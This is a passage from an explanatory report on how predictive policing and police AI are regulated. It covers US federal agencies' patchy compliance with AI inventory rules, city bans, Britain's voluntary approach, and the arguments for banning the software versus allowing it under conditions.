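| Simulation of feedback | Only a duty to limit loops in systems that keep learning | No |
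| Paired queries for a language model | Bias checks required, method left open | Not specified |
| Field trial with stopping rules | Not specified | Pilots exempt |
| Applies to a tool that only ranks places? | No, under the 2026 draft | Federal agencies only, and only if the ranking is a principal basis for a decision |

### Have federal agencies complied?

Compliance has been late and patchy. In January 2026 ICE was using Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app, although the app's impact assessment was unfinished. FedScoop reported that ICE had also not finished the monitoring that would warn it of privacy or civil liberties violations.

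The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, updated its public list of AI uses only in July, more than three months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had by then filled in most of the missing entries for its more than 50 high-impact uses. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, asked what had happened to those tools between April and July, when OMB's rules called for agencies to stop using noncompliant ones.

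Some of the changes made the list less informative. ICE moved its licence plate tool, operational since September 2025, back to "pilot" without giving a reason and deleted the entries on the tool's safeguards. Customs and Border Protection reversed its classification of an app for travellers as high-impact and deleted the risk information it had published. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, said that a system's file contains less information when the department lowers its view of the system's risk.

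There were also improvements. The department reclassified one airport security tool as high-impact, and ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which rated how likely immigrants were to abscond. ICE also disclosed the vendor and risks of a translation tool used in immigration interviews, though the tool had been running for a year before the list showed it as deployed.

Other agencies have had similar gaps. The FBI had nine high-impact AI uses on the Justice Department's 2025 list but had not completed the required assessments of bias, safety and performance, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. A tool missing from the public list gets no outside scrutiny. Lawfare reported that records released in a lawsuit show ICE ran about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public list included only 23.

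These records show whether an agency filled in a form, but not what it tested or what result would have made it stop.

### City bans and state laws

Santa Cruz, California, one of PredPol's first customers, became the first American city to ban predictive policing in June 2020. The ban has an exception that is closer to a testing requirement than the federal memorandum is. The city council can approve a tool if it finds that peer-reviewed research supports both the technology and its data, and that the tool protects civil rights and will not perpetuate bias. Read strictly, the condition on bias is nearly impossible to meet, because no method that learns from police records can guarantee it. Oakland, the setting of the best-known simulation of drug policing, passed its own ban a few months later.

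A city's ban on predictive policing binds only its own police, and what it covers depends on how the city defines the term. A broad definition could include a spreadsheet that counts last year's burglaries, while a narrow one could leave out a forecast built into ordinary police software or an officer's question to a chatbot.

State laws have mostly dealt with other uses of AI. California, for example, passed a law in 2025 that requires police to disclose when AI helped write a report and to keep the first draft. That would help an auditor trace errors in the records, but the law does not cover the choice of patrol areas. Watford (2026), in *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind*, reports that state legislatures and police departments are still working out their rules.

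### Britain's voluntary approach

The British government is encouraging police to forecast crime by place. In August 2025 it announced plans for an interactive crime map of England and Wales by 2030, with AI that combines data from police, councils and social services to predict where crime is likely. It set aside an initial £4 million for prototypes.

No British statute on AI sets out tests for predictive policing maps. Jorgensen and colleagues describe British AI regulation as sector-led and mostly voluntary. Central government departments must publish records of the algorithms they use, but police forces don't have to, and only two police records had been published by 2025. National police guidance advises forces to identify which groups a tool could affect and to check for racial disparities, but it gives little advice on how to do this. Forces rarely carry out or publish such evaluations.

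Equality law comes closest to imposing a legal duty to test. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached its duty under the Equality Act by failing to check whether its face recognition software was biased by race or sex. The same reasoning could apply to crime forecasts, since the duty covers everything a force does, but the court did not specify what check would be sufficient.

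Amnesty International UK wants Parliament to go much further and ban predictive policing. Its February 2025 report found that 32 British forces had used software to forecast crime by place and 11 had used it to predict individuals' behaviour. Amnesty argued that both kinds repeat the racial bias in police records, especially stop-and-search records. The National Police Chiefs' Council replied that the public would expect police to concentrate on areas with the most reported crime, and that visible patrols in hot spots deter violence and antisocial behaviour.

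That reply is an argument for hot spot policing, which has good evidence behind it, but it does not show that the software improves on a map of past crimes. It also does not address the uneven reporting that could make one area look more dangerous than another.

The deliberation study by Jorgensen and colleagues found more room for agreement than this exchange suggests. Half of the participants were police officers, and about half of all participants came from ethnic minorities. They rated hot spot mapping medium-risk, meaning it should be used only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks. By contrast, all four groups that rated tools for predicting whether individuals would reoffend called them unacceptable. They objected to the idea itself, so better testing would not have changed their view.

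Participants still worried that mapping would move crime around like "whack-a-mole", and they preferred to share the maps with other public services as well as police. The organisers recruited mainly through a police programme on racial equality, so people who reject working with the police were probably underrepresented. An earlier study cited by Jorgensen and colleagues found that community members were more likely than experts to question why a crime-mapping tool should exist at all.

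### The case for a ban

The best argument for a ban is that the software has added little. In Pittsburgh, most of the violent crimes that patrols prevented were in places chosen using a one-year count of crimes. A city could therefore ban forecasting software, keep using the count and lose little. It would also avoid the risk of harms that only a field trial can reveal, and the years needed to show a modest benefit.

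A ban is also much easier to enforce than a list of tests. A judge or journalist can more easily find out whether a department has bought a tool than whether it ran a simulation properly. At the federal level, for example, Homeland Security was able to miss a deadline, reclassify tools and remove entries from its own list.

The weakness of a ban is that it changes neither the police records nor the officers. Like PredPol, a count map sends patrols to any neighbourhood where residents report more crime. If analysts choose the areas by hand, their reasoning may be harder to inspect. A ban that also covered count maps would give up the best-supported way of choosing hot spots.

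### The case for conditional use

Supporters of conditional use argue that, since police must send officers somewhere anyway, software has the advantage of recording every place it chooses, so outsiders can compare those places with crime and with who lives there. Some of the people most exposed to police are also the most exposed to violence, and Pittsburgh's patrols reduced that violence with very few arrests. A rule allowing only tools that had passed their tests would keep such benefits and exclude systems like Plainfield's. The R Street Institute similarly argues that the promise of these tools depends on careful use, proof that they work and proper safeguards.

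Testing can lead police to stop using a tool. Jorgensen and colleagues recount that Essex Police paused live face recognition in March 2026 after a study found that it performed significantly differently for Black people. But Essex did so voluntarily, and a force under more pressure to show results might have kept using it.

Conditions on use therefore depend on someone having the power to refuse a tool. If the department that wants the tool also designs the tests, classifies the risk and grants the waivers, the conditions may delay a harmful tool without preventing its use. Santa Cruz's rule avoids part of this problem by banning the software by default and requiring elected officials to find evidence before they lift the ban. They would still need someone independent to judge that evidence, and a clearer standard than a promise that the software will never perpetuate bias.
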